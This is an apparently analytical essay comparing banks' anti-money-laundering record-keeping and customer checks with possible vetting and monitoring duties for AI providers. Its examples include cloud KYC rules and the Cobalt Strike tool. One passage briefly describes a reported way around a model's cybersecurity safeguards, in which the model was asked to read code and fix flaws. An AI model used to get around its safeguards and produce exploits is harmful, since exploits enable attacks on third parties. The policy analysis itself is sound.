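American banks had to keep records long before they had to run formal identity checks. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made them record certain transactions and report large cash ones, currently those above $10,000. Since 1996 they have also filed suspicious activity reports on customers whose transactions look criminal.

One of the earliest know-your-customer rules was a 1977 agreement among Swiss banks, which followed a scandal at Credit Suisse's branch in Chiasso. In December 1998, US regulators proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required banks to learn where each customer's money normally came from and watch for anything unusual. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, received about 250,000 comments, nearly all of them hostile and many concerned with privacy. The regulators withdrew the proposal after three months.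 The attacks of September 11, 2001 made the public much more afraid of terrorism. Congress then told banks to verify the identity of everyone who opened an account, although nobody had answered the privacy objection, and the rules took effect in 2003.

### Millions of reports

Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. FinCEN, the US Treasury office that collects the reports, published these figures in its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

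Banks review many alerts for each suspicious activity report they file. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 of them for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year, their systems raised about 16 million alerts, from which staff produced about 640,000 reports. At the median bank that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, 4% of reports led to one. If that rate held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to an inquiry. Such a low rate is expected from the base rates when most customers are honest.

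Banks also have a reason to report too much, because regulators fine them for missing a criminal but not for reporting an innocent customer. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) showed that raising the fines can make the reports less useful. A bank that fears a large enough fine reports everything, and investigators can no longer tell which cases the bank finds worrying. A law that punished AI providers only for missed misuse would encourage them to report too much as well.

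FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank. According to the Justice Department, TD's automated monitoring had left out 92% of its transaction volume for six years. One money-laundering network moved more than $470 million through the bank, helped by employees who accepted gift cards. Like every other American bank, TD had a customer identification program, but it was little use because the bank did not monitor most of its customers' transactions.

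### Whether anyone uses the reports

The share of reports that investigators use is small, while the share of investigations that use reports is large.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Reports that led to a law enforcement inquiry, median large US bank, 2017 | 4% |
| Reports that European authorities investigated further, according to Europol in 2017 | About 10% |
| US tax-crime investigations that began with a bank filing, fiscal 2025 | 11.7% |
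| US tax-crime investigations whose main subject had at least one filing, fiscal 2025 | 88.6% |
| Active FBI investigations with links to filings, fiscal 2025 | 15.1% to 47.6%, depending on the program |

These figures are compatible. If banks filed 1,000 reports and the police ran 50 investigations, 40 of which each used a different report, only 4% of the reports would have been useful, but 80% of the investigations would have used one.

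The FBI's figures are similar. In the five programs that FinCEN lists, about 20,000 suspicious activity reports named someone the FBI was investigating, equal to about 0.4% of a year's filings. Other agencies also use the reports, so the total share used must be higher. Across the whole FBI, about 15.4% of active investigations were linked to bank filings in fiscal 2023, according to RegReport's *In ’23 annual review, FinCEN shows how money-laundering reports linked to 15%* (2024).

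Defenders of the system say that counting reports is a poor way to judge the value of keeping records. Guy Ficco, who heads criminal investigation at the Internal Revenue Service, called the filings "essential puzzle pieces" in Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. His agents searched the data in 94% of their cases. Only 11.7% of their investigations began with a filing, so most must have begun another way, such as with an informant, before agents found that a bank had already filed a report on the suspect.

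That is good evidence that old records help, though the 88.6% overstates how much. In two-thirds of the investigations, a bank had reported a large cash transaction by the main subject, which banks do automatically. People who run cash businesses are likely to have such reports and to interest tax investigators, so the report may have added nothing. FinCEN also found that 91% of the users it surveyed thought the data valuable, but warned that few people had responded.

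US banks must keep most of their records for five years, while Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations with its Mythos-class models after 30 days. If a victim reported misuse three months later, a bank would still have records to investigate, but an AI provider might not. However, AI logs reveal far more about customers than lists of payments do, so keeping them for five years would intrude much more on privacy.

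### What the system catches and what it costs

Most estimates suggest that authorities take a very small share of criminal money. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that they seized or froze less than 1% of the proceeds laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol estimated in 2016 that authorities in the European Union finally confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. Both percentages are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money exists, but the true figure would have to be many times higher for the anti-money-laundering system to look like an effective barrier.

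Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, estimated in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that anti-money laundering policy affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances and costs banks and businesses more than 100 times what the authorities recover. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed more than 14,000 people on compliance and spent about $2.4 billion on it in a year. A 2020 US Government Accountability Office (GAO) study of 11 banks found that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026) notes that FinCEN now counts $10 billion in savings from deregulation among its achievements, so the government evidently thinks some of the cost was unnecessary.

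The system's defenders point out that comparing costs with seizures leaves out deterrence. The statistics don't include robberies that thieves decide against because they couldn't bank the money, or the fees that drug gangs pay professional launderers. These benefits are real but hard to measure. AI providers have the same problem, since they can count the accounts they ban but not the attackers who never applied.

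Banks do much better when a victim complains quickly. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million stolen through online fraud to FinCEN's Rapid Response Program. The program's partners froze half of that and returned $95.5 million. A bank can sometimes reverse the harm because the stolen money is still in another account, but an AI provider that discovers a stolen database cannot get the copies back.

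### Lawful customers who lose their accounts

Banks can avoid the cost of monitoring a customer by closing the account, which they call de-risking. Suppose an account earns a bank $200 a year but costs $500 to monitor properly. The bank loses money on it even if the customer is almost certainly honest, so it has no reason to investigate further. The GAO estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks near the Mexican border had closed accounts over money-laundering risk in the previous few years. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American nonprofits that work abroad reported trouble with banking.

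These customers can rarely argue their case. US law bars banks from telling customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report on them, because that could warn criminals. An honest charity may therefore lose its account without learning why.

AI providers could easily end up in the same position. A six-person security firm brings in little revenue, and its normal work constantly sets off alarms that staff have to spend time on. A provider under pressure to cut costs might drop such firms as a group. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic faces fines yet for approving the wrong security firm, so they have less reason than banks to turn away anyone who looks risky.

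The comparison with banks is weaker in other respects. An AI provider can read what a customer asked for and refuse a dangerous request on its content alone, while a bank sees only an amount, a date and the two parties. But banks can share their suspicions with one another under a legal scheme for which more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered. About 65,000 of last year's suspicious activity reports mentioned it. A similar scheme for AI companies would help against hackers who divide their work between two of them, as the hacker in Addis Ababa did.

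### The cloud proposal of 2024

Hackers often attack from rented servers so that the traffic appears to come from an ordinary American company. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies renting out computing infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), attackers rented servers briefly, abandoned them after an attack and quickly got new ones. Many went through foreign resellers who might keep no record of their customers' identities, which left investigators with nobody to send a legal demand to.

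The proposal was therefore mostly about tracing attackers afterwards. It would also have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

Commerce had asked for comments in 2021, when the idea was still a presidential order, and received 21. Commenters generally supported verification, but some thought it would be useless because attackers know how to get past identity checks. Most commenters worried about the cost. Cloud companies typically collected only an email address and a payment method, so even a basic passport check would have been new to many of them. Such checks would probably have been hardest on firms like the members of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition), which are mostly small or medium-sized. The coalition filed *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) on their behalf.

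Checking only foreigners is also difficult in practice, because an attacker abroad can claim to live in the United States. To be effective, the rule would have required some verification of everyone.

The Commerce Department let cloud companies apply for an exemption from the identity checks if they had a good enough program for deterring abuse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, supported these programs and argued that good security practice would do more than know-your-customer rules. The argument is reasonable for cloud servers, although businesses also had an interest in avoiding the checks. An attacker with a borrowed passport can pass an identity check, but the attacker's traffic may still reveal the abuse. Auditing is harder for a cloud company than for an AI provider, however, because customers can encrypt what they do on a rented server.

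The proposal seems never to have become law. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists it as unfinished, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the part of the proposal on AI training. A House bill drafted in January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would order Commerce to require identity checks on foreign customers. There would be little need for that bill if the rule were in force.

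Commerce did issue a related rule in November 2026, but its aim is to stop companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes from renting the advanced chips they may not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers". The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from renting out chips remotely.

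The new rule would not catch many hackers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it applies above a total of 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The thief who wants the online shop's customer accounts needs only one cheap server or an account with an AI provider. The rule also depends mainly on who owns the customer rather than what the customer does.

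Checks on ownership also need to be followed by reviews of usage. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a system for halting large AI training runs that would use both customer checks and later reviews of computing logs. They compare it to income tax, which employers withhold in advance and auditors check afterwards. They argue that without the second step, people would secretly evade the first.

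### Does any law require AI providers to verify users or keep logs?

No US federal law in force in December 2026 appears to impose a general duty on AI providers to vet users or audit their use. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws on the most powerful models as dealing instead with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The government has come closest to imposing a duty in its dealings with a single company. Its June 12 order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which amounted to requiring vetting by nationality. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the method consisted essentially of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The government had found a weakness in real-time blocking and responded by restricting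 who could use the model.

Two weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce would let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", which DW described as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the order altogether. Cybersecurity News (2026) reported that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

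The government first restricted who could use the models, then settled for a promise to monitor how people used them. The promise binds only Anthropic, but it has some force because Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic needs some way to detect malicious activity before it can disclose it, so the agreement gives the company a strong reason to keep auditing.

Courts can also require companies to keep logs. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order lasted until September and did not cover business customers with zero data retention.

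The GUARD Act, a bill meant to protect children, would make everyone who uses an AI chatbot prove their identity, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act*. Like any identity check, this would not distinguish a penetration tester from a thief.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. "High-risk" refers to uses such as hiring, policing and border control, so a general model does not fall under this duty merely because it can write exploits. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most powerful general models gives both monitoring and limiting access to vetted users as examples of measures a provider might take, and leaves the choice to the provider.

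China requires both safeguards by law. Its 2023 rules on synthetic content, which cover chatbots, require providers to verify users' real identities, for example by phone or ID number. Its Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months. The government uses these laws to control online speech as well as for security, and they would worry anyone researching government spyware. They don't apply to people who run an open-weight model such as Kimi at home.

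### Cobalt Strike

The seller of Cobalt Strike, a hacking tool, could vet buyers but could not see what they did with it. Raphael Mudge, an American security specialist, released the tool in 2012 so that penetration testers could imitate a skilled intruder. The tester plants a small program called Beacon on a target's computer. Beacon fetches commands from a server that the tester controls and carries them out, which lets the tester collect passwords and move on to other machines in the network. A license cost a few thousand dollars per user per year, and the vendor, now called Fortra, screened the buyers.

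Most criminals got the program without applying for it, by taking trial versions or copies leaked from customers, removing the license checks and sharing the results. In 2022 Google found 275 different copies of the program's main file in circulation, covering 34 versions released over about ten years. The security company Proofpoint counted 161% more attacks using the program in 2020 than in 2019. Ransomware gangs and government hackers relied on it, and Microsoft linked ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries.

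One gang also got past the vetting. Leaked messages from Conti, a ransomware group, showed that it had set aside $60,000 for a genuine license, the journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2022. Half was for the license, and half was to pay a legitimate company to buy it secretly on Conti's behalf.

Each licensed copy contains a number that identifies the customer, and Beacon carries it too. Investigators who find Beacon on a victim's computer can sometimes use the number to trace it to a license. This rudimentary form of auditing works only if the attacker hasn't changed the number, as people who crack the software often do.

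In 2023, a federal judge in New York allowed Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for the healthcare industry, to disrupt the servers that criminals used to control cracked copies of Fortra's hacking tool, Cobalt Strike. The judge did so partly on the grounds that the copies infringed copyright. In June 2024, police in Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency, gave internet companies in 27 countries a list of 690 IP addresses running unauthorized copies. The companies took down 593 of them within a week.

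Fortra reported in March 2025 that the number of unauthorized copies seen on the internet had fallen by 80% in two years. The company and its partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains and cut the average time between finding a malicious server and shutting it down to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

These are impressive results for a company trying to control software it no longer holds, but the vendor reported them itself, and they count visible copies rather than attacks. Some criminals may have hidden their servers better. Others had alternatives, including Sliver, a free penetration-testing tool whose code is public. Microsoft had already reported in 2022 that attackers were adopting it. Attackers who lose access to a closed AI model can similarly switch to an open-weight one. A week is also a long time to leave a server running, because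 some intruders steal a company's data within hours.

### Why a hosted model is easier to control

A vendor that sells downloadable software has to be right about every buyer, because once one of them leaks the tool, criminals will have it no matter how well the vendor vets later buyers. If a tool has 1,000 customers and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks it that year is about 63%.

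A hosted model stays on the provider's computers, and users receive only its answers. If an approved firm lends its account to a criminal, the provider can close that account, and the criminal keeps no copy of the model. Anthropic switched off two models for every customer after receiving an order. Fortra, which sells the hacking tool Cobalt Strike, needed a court, the police and internet companies in dozens of countries to remove most of the cracked copies it could find. A hosted provider can also see how people use its model and quickly change the safeguards, while an old cracked copy of Cobalt Strike still works as it did when someone cracked it.

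This makes mistakes in vetting less costly for AI providers than they were for Fortra, provided that someone examines the records.

The advantage would disappear if someone stole the model's files, because the thief could run the model without the provider, as Conti could run Cobalt Strike without Fortra. It also does not extend to what the model has already written. If Claude or GPT writes an exploit for an approved tester, the tester can leak it or a criminal can steal it, and the copies will still work after the provider closes the account.
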